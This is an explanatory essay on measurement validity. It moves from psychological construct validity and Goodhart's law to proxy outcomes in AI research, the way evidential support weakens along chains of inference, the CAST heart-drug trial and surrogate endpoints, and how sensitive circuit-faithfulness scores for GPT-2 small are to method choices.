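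Cronbach and Meehl thought that intelligence testing had gone through a similar process. Psychologists first valued Alfred Binet's test because its scores tended to agree with teachers' judgments. By 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained that the child was stupid, psychologists trusted the score and looked for another explanation of the teachers' opinion. But they had less reason to trust the test than physicists had to trust the thermometer, because nobody had a theory of intelligence that explained the scores as the kinetic theory explains the expansion of mercury.

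### Other ways for a measurement to go wrong

A measure is reliable if it gives consistent results when researchers repeat it or change details that should not matter. Reliable measures can still be invalid. Cronbach and Meehl describe a test of how well students interpret data. Its scores depended strongly on a tendency to answer "probably true" rather than "certainly true", whatever the question. A cautious student is likely to be cautious again next month, so the test could give consistent scores while partly measuring caution. Designers can even make a test less valid if they raise its consistency by dropping questions about important parts of the construct. For similar reasons, Schimmack calls even replicable results uninformative if the measures are not valid.

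A result from a valid measure may also fail to generalize to other people or circumstances, which researchers call a lack of external validity. Even if the difficulties questionnaire captured the well-being of British teenagers perfectly, the effect of screens might be different in Brazil. A researcher could check by repeating the study there, but that would not help if the questionnaire did not measure well-being in either country.

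Goodhart's law describes another failure. People usually state it as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, test scores may be a fair guide to what pupils have learned until schools are rewarded for raising them. Teachers then have a reason to coach pupils in test-taking, which can raise scores without improving the pupils' other work, so the scores may no longer reflect what pupils have learned.

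A proxy can be wrong from the start without any such pressure. No teenager tries to get a good score on the difficulties questionnaire, and its questions about fidgeting would be a doubtful measure of happiness even if no researcher had published a result. The two problems need different remedies. Keeping a test secret or changing it every year can reduce the effect of coaching, but it doesn't fix a test that never measured the right thing.

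Both problems can affect the same measure. Higgins, Gillett and colleagues (2024), in *Proxy failure and poor measurement practices in psychological science*, argue that making a proxy easier to read can make it less faithful to what it stands for. Researchers who prefer measures that reduce a complicated state to one convenient number may choose a poor proxy and then be rewarded for the results it produces.

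### The same effect on the proxy and the target

Researchers who study large AI models use proxies because the experiments they want to run cost too much. Training a leading language model takes tens of thousands of specialized chips, so researchers don't train one twice just to measure the effect of a change. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) defines exactly when a cheaper substitute is adequate.

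They start with the training recipe, which covers everything the developers control, such as the model's design and its training data. A treatment is a change to the recipe, and an outcome is something the researchers care about, such as a test score. The effect of the treatment is the average outcome with the change minus the average outcome without it:

τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

Here ψ is the recipe, a is the treatment, y is the outcome, ∅ stands for no change, and E means the average over random variation in training. A proxy outcome y′ is valid for the question if the treatment has the same effect on it as on the target outcome:

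τ(a, y; ψ) = τ(a, y′; ψ)

Suppose adding mathematical texts to the training data raises a model's score on a long test from 60% to 64%, and its score on a short version of the test from 50% to 54%. The short version is harder, but both scores rise by 4 points, so it is a valid proxy for measuring the effect of adding the texts. If another change raised the long score by 4 points and the short one by only 1, the short version would not be a valid proxy for measuring that change's effect. On this definition, a measure is valid for a particular treatment and training recipe, so researchers cannot certify it once for every use. Medical researchers have the same concern about surrogate endpoints, such as blood pressure used in place of heart attacks.

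König and colleagues cite research in which methods for estimating a model's full test score from a few questions failed for the best-performing models. A developer who relied on these estimates could overlook the best model.

The researchers can also replace the treatment with a proxy, a′, which is valid if it has the same effect on the outcome as the real treatment. In their privacy example, developers want to know how much an outsider could learn about private documents in a language model's pre-training data, the huge collection of text that the model learns from first. Repeating the pre-training with and without the documents would cost too much. Instead, researchers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a small set of documents, and then try to extract information about those documents.

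But a model typically sees each document once in pre-training and several times in these fine-tuning experiments, and more repetition makes it leak more. Models also tend to forget documents they saw only once, early in pre-training. According to König and colleagues, the experiments therefore tend to overstate the leakage, and developers who trust them may sacrifice performance for protection they don't need.

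The researchers have measured the effect of fine-tuning, when the question was about pre-training. This error can occur even if the experiment is reliable, because it could give the same inflated answer every time. It is also different from a failure to generalize from a small model to a large one, because the researchers can fine-tune the model they care about. Goodhart's law does not explain the error either, because the proxy would overstate the leakage even if nobody were optimizing for the proxy.

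Researchers can check directly that the effects are equal only by running the expensive experiment at least once, and they then have to assume that the match will hold for similar questions. The equation also makes literal sense only if the proxy and the target share a scale. For example, researchers often use a model's error at predicting text in place of its score on a task, but a 0.02 fall in error cannot equal a 3-point rise in score. They need a rule for converting one into the other, and that rule is another assumption to check.

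König and colleagues also take the target outcome as given. They ask whether a short test can stand in for a long one, but not whether the long one measures reasoning. For well-being, that second question is the main difficulty, because there is no undisputed measurement to compare the questionnaire with.

### When a distance becomes "creativity"

Researchers who analyse text with computers can easily get a number to stand for almost any construct. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings usually get similar lists. If each list is treated as a point in space, the distance between two points shows how different the texts are. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) object in *The Proxy Presumption* that researchers often call this distance "novelty" or "creativity" without showing that it measures either.

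The distance also depends on topic, style and length, and the paper shows why this is a problem even in an ideal case. Suppose an embedding consists of one part, c, that contains only the construct and another, z, that contains everything else. The squared distance between texts i and j is then the sum of two differences:

‖eᵢ − eⱼ‖² = ‖cᵢ − cⱼ‖² + ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖²

If two stories differ by 1 in creativity and by 9 in everything else, their total difference is 10. If another two differ by 4 in creativity and by 1 in everything else, their total difference is 5. The second pair differs more in creativity but has the smaller total.

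Real embeddings don't have separate parts for creativity, topic and style. Li and colleagues adapt a proof that, under certain assumptions, a model that learns only from unlabelled texts cannot separate these factors. If the hidden factors behind the texts follow a bell curve that looks the same in every direction, rotating them changes which mixture of factors lies along each axis but leaves the probability of every text the same. The texts alone therefore cannot show which direction is creativity. Researchers have to add information, such as people's ratings or pairs of texts that differ in only one respect.

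Papers that propose a measure of a theoretical concept seldom give enough evidence that it measures that concept. Li and colleagues examined 17 influential papers that proposed computational measures of social concepts and judged that 11 fully established reliability. Only one fully showed that its measure agreed with an independent measure of the same concept, and none fully ruled out that the measure was tracking something else, such as topic or style. Li and colleagues applied strict criteria and did not have a second person code the papers independently, so the exact counts matter less than the contrast between reliability and validity.

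None of the three accounts of validity supports the renaming. Even an operationalist should object, because Bridgman's rule is that the same procedure defines the same concept, and according to the paper, researchers use nearly identical procedures for different, sometimes contradictory, concepts. A researcher working from a network of laws would expect the distance to agree with expert ratings of creativity and to be largely unrelated to topic. To satisfy Borsboom's conditions, the researcher would have to show that making a text more creative, while changing nothing else, changes the score. Li and colleagues suggest a similar method, in which researchers have a language model rewrite a text without the quality of interest and then subtract the rewritten version's score from the original's. This works only if the rewriting changes nothing else.

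Their worked example, which measures gratitude rather than creativity, shows how hard it is to decide what counts as "everything else". They built the measure from embeddings of short comments and tried eight versions, which agreed well. But topic and style features predicted about 78% of the variation in the scores, which they treat as a warning. This warning is hard to interpret because the "topic" features came from the words in the comments, and people express gratitude with words like "thanks". Such words are evidence of gratitude, but they can also mislead the measure. It scored a sarcastic "thank you" as real gratitude, so it probably relied on such words too much. Researchers need a theory of gratitude to decide how much a measure should rely on them.

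### Networks of laws for language models

Developers commonly measure a language model's abilities with a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. If the problems look like reasoning problems, developers may report the score as the model's reasoning ability. Freiesleben argues that they should start with a network of laws and then design the benchmark.

Freiesleben illustrates this with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used account of human cognitive abilities. In this theory, reasoning consists of narrower tasks, such as continuing a number sequence or working out what follows from two statements. Reasoning should also correlate with working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, and, in Freiesleben's example, be unrelated to emotional intelligence. Researchers would build a benchmark for each task and check that it agrees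 with other benchmarks for the same task. They would then combine the results into a score for each ability and check whether these scores correlate across many models as the theory predicts. If they don't, Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because methods for designing them are still immature.

The theory describes people, and models may be organized quite differently. Some studies suggest that language models can do very well at reasoning and badly at working memory, which would be surprising in a person. A model may also have memorized the answers to test questions in its training data. Freiesleben accepts that the network may need to change, but thinks the human theory is the right place to start because people understand the word "reasoning" from its use about other people. That is a good argument about what the word should mean, but it gives less reason to expect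 the same laws to hold for models.

Borsboom complained that networks in psychology can rarely identify a construct unambiguously. Freiesleben replies that this may be a practical limit, because psychologists struggle to give the same people dozens of tests, whereas researchers can easily run one model on many benchmarks.

More benchmarks will not help much, however, if scores on nearly all of them rise and fall together. Larger models with more training tend to do better at most tasks, so two abilities are likely to be positively correlated even if the theory connecting them is false, as with the background correlations among Meehl's high-school students. The prediction that two abilities are unrelated is riskier, but its failure might show only that some models in the sample were better at everything. Researchers could learn more by comparing models of similar overall ability. If the ones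 that are unusually good at reasoning are also unusually good at working memory, model size is a much less likely explanation.

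## How evidence weakens on its way from measurement to theory

Researchers often argue from evidence to a theory in steps. If frequent screen users get worse questionnaire scores, that is evidence that they are less happy. If they are less happy, that is evidence that screens make teenagers unhappy. But the scores may not be evidence for the theory, because support does not always carry over from one step to the next. Even when it does, it usually gets weaker.

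Suppose someone rolls a fair die out of sight and truthfully reports that it landed on 1 or 2. This raises the probability that it landed on 2 or 3 from one third to one half. Learning only that it landed on 2 or 3 would raise the probability of 3 or 4 from one third to one half. But the report that it landed on 1 or 2 lowers the probability of 3 or 4 to zero. "2 or 3" supports "3 or 4" only because the number might be 3, and the report has already ruled out 3.

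A relation is transitive if it holds between A and C whenever it holds between A and B and between B and C. Logical entailment is transitive, but support is not. Roche and Shogenji give an everyday example in *Confirmation, Transitivity, and Moore*. Academic philosophers are more likely than other people to have a doctorate, and people with a doctorate are more likely to be well paid, but it does not follow that academic philosophers are more likely to be well paid.

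### When support carries over

The philosopher Tomoji Shogenji found a condition under which support is transitive. Shogenji (2003), in *A Condition for Transitivity in Probabilistic Support*, proved that it carries over if the intermediate claim "screens off" the evidence from the conclusion. Let T be a theory, I an intermediate claim and M a measured result, and write P(M|T) for the probability of M given T. I screens off T from M if T makes no further difference to the probability of M once we know whether I is true:

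P(M | I and T) = P(M | I and not T)

P(M | not I and T) = P(M | not I and not T)

In the screen-time example, T is "screens make teenagers unhappy", I is "frequent users are less happy" and M is "frequent users get worse scores". I screens off T from M if the reason frequent users are or aren't less happy has no effect on their scores. There is no screening off in the die example. Given "2 or 3", the probability of "3 or 4" is one half, but adding "1 or 2" leaves only the number 2, so the probability drops to zero.

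Shogenji's result follows from a short calculation. M can come about with I or without it, so under screening off

P(M|T) = P(M|I) × P(I|T) + P(M|not I) × P(not I|T).

The same equation holds with "not T" in place of T. Subtracting one from the other gives

P(M|T) − P(M|not T) = [P(M|I) − P(M|not I)] × [P(I|T) − P(I|not T)].

Each bracket is the gap at one link, meaning how much more probable a claim is if its neighbour is true than if it is false. If both gaps are positive, their product is positive too, so M supports T. Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2021) say in *Screening off generalized* that Hans Reichenbach, the philosopher who coined the term "screening off", had worked out the mathematics in a 1956 book and probably saw what it implied.

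The product is also positive if both gaps are negative. Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2013), in *Transitivity and partial screening off*, point out that under screening off, two steps that each count against the next claim together amount to support. A prediction can therefore succeed because of two mistakes. If screens made teenagers happier, but the questionnaire gave happy teenagers worse scores, frequent users would score worse, as the theory that screens are harmful predicts.

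### How quickly support shrinks

Even when support carries over from one claim to the next, it can weaken. Roche and Shogenji (2014) proved in *Dwindling Confirmation* that under screening off, evidence supports each claim in a chain less than the one before it. The theorem applies if each claim supports the next and neither entails the other. If some claims entail their neighbors, support may stay level, but it can't grow. In the example, the questionnaire scores support "frequent users are less happy" more than they support "screens make teenagers unhappy".

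Philosophers disagree about how to measure the support that evidence gives a hypothesis. Some subtract the hypothesis's probability before the evidence from its probability afterwards, while others divide the later probability by the earlier one. Roche and Shogenji list 13 such measures, and their theorem holds for all of them.

When each claim is simply true or false, the product formula gives the amount of support lost, which the theorem leaves unspecified. In a longer chain, where each claim screens off everything before it from everything after it, the gap between the theory and the result is the product of the gaps at all the links.

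Suppose each claim in the chain from theory to result has a probability of 0.9 if the previous one is true and 0.1 if it is false. With one link, the gap between the result's probability if the theory is true and if it is false is 0.8, and the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. With four links, the gap shrinks to 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. The result then has a probability of about 0.705 if the theory is true and 0.295 if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is only about 2.4. A reader who starts with 20% confidence in the theory should end up at 69% after seeing the result of the one-link test, but at 37% after seeing the result of the four-link test.

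If the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, the gap after four links is less than 0.03. The likelihood ratio is then 1.05, which raises the reader's confidence from 20% to 21%. The table shows the likelihood ratio for chains of different lengths.

| Number of links | 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.7 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 9 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 50 | 4.6 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 25 | 2.4 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 9.9 | 1.2 | 1.0002 |

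Improving the strong links in a chain of evidence does little to make up for the weak ones, because under screening off the likelihood ratio of the whole chain cannot exceed that of any link. For example, suppose an instrument detects an intermediate fact half the time when it is present and gives a false alarm one time in a thousand when it is absent, for a likelihood ratio of 500. If the intermediate fact has a probability of 0.7 when the theory is true and 0.3 when it is false, a detection favours the theory by a ratio of only 2.3. Repeating the study wouldn't help, because even certainty about the intermediate fact would give a ratio of 2.3.

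Every link in a chain of evidence can provide strong support without the chain as a whole doing so. Roche shows in *Evidential support, transitivity, and screening-off* that, wherever the threshold for "substantial" support is set, each link can meet it while the whole chain does not. This holds for any measure of support that meets two modest conditions, but how much support can disappear depends on the measure. Nearly all of it can disappear when support is measured by dividing the new probability by the old one. Suppose some evidence raises the probability of a claim from 1 in a trillion to 1 in 10 million, and the claim, if true, would raise the probability of a theory from 1 in a million to 1 in 10. Each step multiplies a probability by 100,000. But the claim is still almost certainly false even given the evidence, so the evidence raises the theory's probability only from 1 in a million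 to about 1.01 in a million.

Information theory has a similar result, the data-processing inequality. It concerns mutual information, which is how much we can expect to learn about one variable by observing another. If two variables are connected only through a third, we can expect to learn no more about the first by observing the second than by observing the third. For a theory with a 50% chance of being true, one link at 0.9 and 0.1 provides 0.53 bits of information (one bit would settle the question), and four such links provide 0.12. Statisticians therefore can't extract more information about the theory from questionnaire scores than the scores contain. The inequality is about averages over all possible results, whereas Roche and Shogenji's theorem applies to the particular result a researcher obtained.

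Some researchers apply the idea of multiplying losses to tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. In many of these tests, one language model writes the tasks, another plays the user and a third judges the agent's work. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, suggests that if these stages lose 30%, 20% and 25% of the "valid signal", at most 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 42%, remains. Caban offers this only as a rule of thumb, which is appropriate because the product formula applies to gaps between probabilities, and nobody has shown that percentages of valid signal behave the same way. There was also no usable estimate of the loss at the judging stage for the benchmarks Caban examined.

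### When the theory affects the result by another route

If I does not screen off T from M, the product of the gaps is only part of the answer. Atkinson and Peijnenburg adapt an equation of Shogenji's that holds for any three claims:

P(M|T) − P(M|not T) = σ + κ₁ + κ₂

Here σ is the product of the two gaps, which is the support that passes through I. The other terms are the influence that T has on M when I is true (κ₁) and when I is false (κ₂). The first of them is

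κ₁ = [P(M | I and T) − P(M | I and not T)] × P(I|T) × P(I|not T) / P(I),

and κ₂ is the same with "not I" in place of I. Under screening off both are zero. In the die example, with T as "1 or 2", I as "2 or 3" and M as "3 or 4", σ is +1/16, κ₁ is −6/16 and κ₂ is −3/16. The total is −1/2. A little support does pass through "2 or 3", but the direct conflict between "1 or 2" and "3 or 4" overwhelms it.

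The extra influence can also help. In *A weaker condition for transitivity in probabilistic support*, Roche (2012) imagines that your reliable daughter tells you the neighbour has bought a Ferrari. Her report supports the claim that the car is a Ferrari, which supports the claim that it is a sports car. Even if the car is not a Ferrari, her report makes it more likely to be a sports car, because people seldom mistake a family car for a Ferrari. Roche proved that support carries over from the evidence to the final claim whenever the extra influence is not negative, whether the intermediate claim is true or false.

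Under this weaker condition, a conclusion can even be more probable given the original evidence than given the intermediate claim. Atkinson and Peijnenburg's example is Queen Victoria's son Leopold, who had haemophilia, an inherited blood-clotting disorder. His grandson Rupert could inherit it through Leopold's daughter Alice. If Alice was a carrier, Rupert's risk was one half. Given only that Leopold had the disease, Rupert's risk was slightly higher, because there was a small chance that Alice had the disease herself, in which case Rupert was certain to inherit it.

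Atkinson and Peijnenburg weaken the condition further. T may count against M both when I is true and when it is false, as long as this does not cancel all the support that passes through I. They illustrate this with 700 operations for kidney stones. Removing the stone through a tube succeeded in 83% of cases, and open surgery succeeded in 78%. But open surgery did better on both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). The tube had the better overall record because surgeons used it mostly on small stones, which are easier to remove. So the fact that a patient had the tube operation is evidence that it succeeded, even though open surgery had a better chance of success for stones of either size.

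In a test of a theory, the extra influence can make the evidence stronger or weaker than the product formula implies. Suppose screens make teenagers unhappy by reducing their sleep. Tired teenagers may also find it hard to concentrate, which would lower their scores regardless of how happy they are. Low scores would then support the theory more strongly than the formula implies. But if the theory also made higher scores likely by some other route, low scores would support the theory less, or count against it. Researchers who have not checked for such routes don't know whether their estimate is too high or too low.

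### Heart drugs that improved the proxy and killed patients

Doctors made a fatal mistake of this kind in the 1980s. Survivors of a heart attack often have extra, premature heartbeats, and those who do are more likely to die suddenly. Some drugs could suppress these beats, so they seemed likely to save lives. Researchers set up the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial to test whether suppressing the beats with encainide, flecainide or moricizine would reduce deaths (American College of Cardiology, *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, 2010).

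The trial enrolled patients who had survived a heart attack, had at least six premature beats an hour, and had mild symptoms or none. Before comparing the drugs with a placebo, the investigators gave them to all 2,309 recruits and checked the effect with a portable heart monitor. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), the drugs initially suppressed the premature beats in 1,727 recruits, or 75%. The investigators then randomly assigned these patients to a drug or a placebo, so everyone in the comparison had already improved on the proxy.

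After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo, and the investigators stopped that part of the trial. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reported a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) and 26 among 743 on placebo (3.5%).

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
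|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart conditions | 17 | 5 |
| Causes unrelated to the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

Doctors had prescribed the drugs to prevent deaths from irregular heartbeats, but those deaths were much more common among patients who took the drugs than among those who did not. The investigators could not explain why. Monitoring other signs would not have revealed the danger either, because fainting, angina, heart failure and non-fatal heart attacks were about equally common in both groups.

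A drug can improve the proxy and still do harm, as these invented figures, chosen to match the final death rates, illustrate. Suppose 90% of patients on a drug have few premature beats, compared with 10% on placebo. In the placebo group, 2% of patients with few premature beats die, as do 3.7% of those with many, for an overall rate of 3.5%. If treatment made no difference to the death rate among patients with similar numbers of premature beats, the same rates would apply to patients on the drug, and only 2.2% of them would die. But if the drug also does harm in another way, the rates might be 8.1% for treated patients with few premature beats and 9.9% for those with many, or 8.3% overall.

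In these figures, patients with few premature beats are safer than other patients on the same treatment. Yet if half the patients take the drug, 7.5% of those with few beats die, against 4.3% of those with many, because most of those with few beats are on the drug. Having fewer beats would be a good sign only as long as nobody used the drug to suppress beats. The trial does not show that this happened. Another possibility is that premature beats are only a symptom of a damaged heart, in which case suppressing them would do no good and any side effect could make the drug harmful overall.

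Philosophers disagree about what the case shows. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* describes how Howick used it to argue that doctors should trust statistics about outcomes more than reasoning about mechanisms. Holman replied that the financial interests of drug companies had distorted the evidence, so the case is a poor basis for a general ranking of the two. Whoever is right, only a trial that counted deaths could test the claim that the drugs saved lives.

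Doctors may since have applied the trial's own result too broadly. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, argues that they extended it to patients with quite different heart conditions, whom the trial had not studied. The step from "this drug killed patients in the trial" to "this drug would kill my patient" also needs evidence.

### When a surrogate can replace the real outcome

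In medical terms, the premature beats were a surrogate endpoint and death was the true endpoint. Prentice (1989) proposed a strict definition of a surrogate in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*. A measure qualifies only if testing whether a treatment affects it is a valid way to test whether the treatment affects the true endpoint. This definition is less demanding than König and colleagues' standard for a proxy in AI research, because it doesn't require the two effects to be the same size.

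To apply the definition, researchers usually check four conditions, which *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, a study of multiple sclerosis, lists as follows:

1. The treatment has a significant effect on the true endpoint.
2. The treatment has a significant effect on the surrogate.
3. The surrogate and the true endpoint are correlated.
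4. After adjustment for the surrogate, the treatment no longer has a significant effect on the true endpoint.

The fourth condition is a statistical test for screening off. Once researchers know a patient's surrogate value, learning which treatment the patient received should not change their estimate of the patient's risk. The invented heart drug fails this test because, among patients with few beats, 8.1% die on the drug and 2% on placebo.

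These conditions are hard to use. To check the first and the fourth, researchers need a trial that measures the true endpoint, which they wanted to avoid by using a surrogate. Even if a surrogate meets the conditions with one drug, they still have to assume that the next drug affects the outcome only through the surrogate. A small trial may also seem to meet the fourth condition because it has too few patients to detect a remaining effect. Molenberghs and colleagues (2002) note that Prentice's conditions match his definition exactly only when the endpoints have two possible values, such as alive or dead.

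Adjusting for a surrogate is also different from controlling it in an experiment. Suppose a badly damaged heart causes both premature beats and death. Placebo patients with few premature beats will mostly have healthier hearts, while some treated patients with few premature beats will have damaged hearts whose extra beats the drug suppresses. A researcher who compares treated and placebo patients with equal numbers of premature beats is therefore comparing sicker people with healthier ones, and can find a false effect or miss a real one. For such reasons, *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* warns that a surrogate can meet Prentice's conditions without any causal connection between the treatment's effects on the surrogate and on the outcome. It also describes the "surrogate paradox", in which a treatment makes the outcome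 worse even though it improves a surrogate associated with better outcomes.

The guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* calls the conditions conceptually important but of limited practical use. Researchers now often combine many trials instead and check whether the treatments that improved the surrogate most also improved the true endpoint most. This is better evidence because it tests the link across several treatments, but the link can still fail for a new drug.

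### Why physicists can use long chains

One objection is that physicists learn a great deal from much longer chains of inference. When they first detected gravitational waves in 2015, they inferred from changes in laser light that mirrors had moved by less than the width of a proton, and from that movement that two black holes had collided more than a billion light years away. If evidence always weakened with each step, this detection should have been nearly worthless.

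This is consistent with Roche and Shogenji's theorem, because the loss at each link can be very small. In the table above, ten links at 0.99 and 0.01 give a higher likelihood ratio than a single link at 0.9 and 0.1. Physicists can get links this strong because they test many of them separately. For example, they pushed the mirrors with a second laser of known power to see how the detector responded to a movement of known size. They also had two detectors about 3,000 kilometres apart, so a passing lorry could not explain a signal that appeared in both.

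Testing a link gives researchers better reason to rely on it, though it doesn't make the link stronger. Suppose a chain has four links, each of which either works or is broken. When a link works, the next claim has a probability of 0.99 if the previous claim is true and 0.01 if it is false. When a link is broken, the probability is 0.5 either way. If researchers have tested nothing and give each link an independent 50% chance of working, the average gap between the two probabilities at each link is 0.49. A successful prediction then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.1. If separate tests raise their confidence in each link to 95%, the same prediction has a likelihood ratio of 7.

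A longer chain still weakens the evidence more, but one untested link can weaken it more than several tested ones. If the researchers are 95% confident in three of the four links and have never checked the last, the likelihood ratio falls from 7 to 2.3. The last link may have gone unchecked because it is one of the unstated steps in what Meehl called a loose chain.

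## Circuits in neural networks and the scores used to confirm them

When interpretability researchers propose a circuit, they usually test it by disabling everything outside it and measuring how much of the network's behaviour remains. They call the result a faithfulness score. A high score shows that the circuit can produce the behaviour under the conditions of the experiment. To conclude that the network normally uses the circuit to produce that behaviour, researchers need further assumptions. They have examined several of these closely for one circuit in a small language model.

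### How GPT-2 small picks a name

GPT-2 small is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it assigns a higher probability to "Mary" than to "John" as the next word. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to explain how it does this. They generated many such sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects. Researchers still use the task to try out new methods, as in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

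A language model gives every possible next word a number called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Wang and colleagues measured the model's preference by subtracting the wrong name's logit from the right name's. The difference averaged 3.56. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model preferred the right name in 99.3% of the sentences.

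Wang and colleagues proposed that the model finds the names in the sentence, discards any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. They assigned these steps to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. "Duplicate token" heads detect that "John" has occurred before and pass on its position. "Inhibition" heads use this signal to reduce the attention that "name mover" heads give to "John", and the name movers then copy "Mary" to the output. An earlier workshop version of *Interpretability in the Wild* listed 28 heads, so the choice of which heads to include was partly a matter of judgment.

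The researchers found the heads by working backwards from the output. They replaced one head's activation at a time with its activation from a sentence about three unrelated people, and let the change reach only certain later components. If the model's preference for the right name fell sharply, the head probably mattered. They also checked what individual heads do. For example, when they simulated a name mover attending only to one name, that name was among the five words the head promoted most in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. These checks support claims about single heads. Wang and colleagues used faithfulness to test the whole circuit.

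### Where the 87% comes from

Zero is an arbitrary value to give a head's activation when ablating it, and later parts of the network may depend on the head's usual output. Wang and colleagues therefore used mean ablation, replacing each activation outside the circuit with its average over other sentences. These sentences followed the same templates but had three different names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". The average keeps what the sentences have in common, such as the fact that a name should come next, but contains no information about which name is right.

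With every head outside the circuit ablated in this way, the average logit difference was 3.10, or 0.46 less than the full model's. The score is the ratio of the two averages:

3.10 / 3.56 = 0.87, or 87%.

The 87% figure does not mean that the circuit picks the right name in 87% of sentences or accounts for 87% of the computation. The researchers also left the model's feed-forward layers, the blocks of neurons between the attention layers, running throughout. When they disabled all of these layers except the first, the model could no longer do the task. So the claim, strictly, is that the 26 heads do the task with help from other components that nobody has explained.

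### Why an incomplete circuit can score well

Wang and colleagues recognized that a faithful circuit can leave out much of the mechanism. They imagined a model with two identical circuits running in parallel, which gives the right answer if either circuit does. Each circuit alone would score 100%, but describing only one would omit half of what the model does.

GPT-2 small has backup components of this kind. When the researchers disabled all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. The researchers added eight of these "backup" heads to the circuit. They then tested whether the circuit was complete by disabling the same heads in the circuit and in the full model, which should still behave alike if the circuit is missing nothing important. The two did behave alike when the researchers chose heads at random or by role. But when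 the researchers searched for the heads that would cause the greatest mismatch, they found sets that made the circuit and the model differ by as much as 3.09, nearly as much as the original preference.

They also tested a simpler circuit that left out the backup heads and a few heads that work against the right answer. Its average logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the 26-head circuit's, but it was easier to show that the simpler circuit was incomplete. Researchers who chose between the two circuits by faithfulness score alone would have kept the less complete one.

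Another of their tests was more informative about the proposed algorithm. If the model works by discarding repeated names, it should make more mistakes when both names occur twice. The researchers added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last one, and the model then preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the increase. This contrast would be surprising if the model ignored repetition, so the likelihood ratio favours the algorithm. The test is less informative about the 26 heads, because a different set of heads could carry out the same algorithm.

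### How the score depends on the method

Researchers who measure faithfulness have to decide what to disable, what to put in its place and how to average the results. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all the same choices. The field had still not settled on a standard in 2026, when Barez, Wu and colleagues, in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, proposed a unified framework for evaluating such claims.

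Miller and colleagues measured the name-picking circuit again while varying the method. Their most important change was to ablate connections instead of heads. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of heads with particular connections between them, but they tested it by ablating whole heads, so the heads they kept could still communicate through connections outside the circuit. When Miller and colleagues cut those connections too, at the word positions the circuit specifies, the median score rose well above 100%, which means the isolated circuit favored the right name more strongly than the whole model did. This is a worse match, because a circuit that behaves like the model should score 100%.

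| Change to the original method | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of heads | Much higher, with a median well over 100% |
| Insert activations from one other sentence instead of an average | Lower (p = 0.00001 for heads, not significant for connections) |
| Ignore the word positions that the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Use more sentences to compute the average activations | Higher |
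| Use only sentences in which the repeated name comes first | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each sentence, then average | Much higher |

The last change is to average the same results differently. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 5 on one sentence and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 4 and 2. Both averages are 3, so the ratio of averages is 100%. But the circuit recovers 80% of the difference on the first sentence and 200% on the second, so the average of the ratios is 140%. The ratio of averages can therefore be 100% even when the circuit doesn't match the model on any sentence.

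The real data varied even more. Some sentences had scores of tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model has almost no preference, because the calculation then divides by a number close to zero. Even the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points. Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences. They would expect a circuit that describes the mechanism well to have similar scores across sentences.

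Other circuits are just as sensitive to the choice of replacement activations. One circuit in the language model Pythia recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When Miller and colleagues inserted activations from a sentence about an athlete in a different sport, the circuit's accuracy fell to zero, because those activations promoted a particular wrong answer. With average activations, even a fully ablated model would be right about a third of the time by guessing. Published scores can also be far from a perfect match with the full model. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, a 2024 paper on how models interpret ambiguous sentences, reports a logit difference 3.48 times the full model's for one circuit and 0.07 times for another.

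Miller and colleagues think researchers often can't say which method gives the true score until they specify what counts as part of the task. They used tiny networks compiled from known programs, one of which calculates what fraction of the letters so far are x's. One connection in that network carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Setting this connection to zero breaks the network, but inserting its value from another input changes nothing, so the connection belongs to the circuit only under the first method. An earlier study had judged three automatic circuit-finding methods against the wrong version of the circuit, and they appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation to search for the circuit and to define the correct one, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

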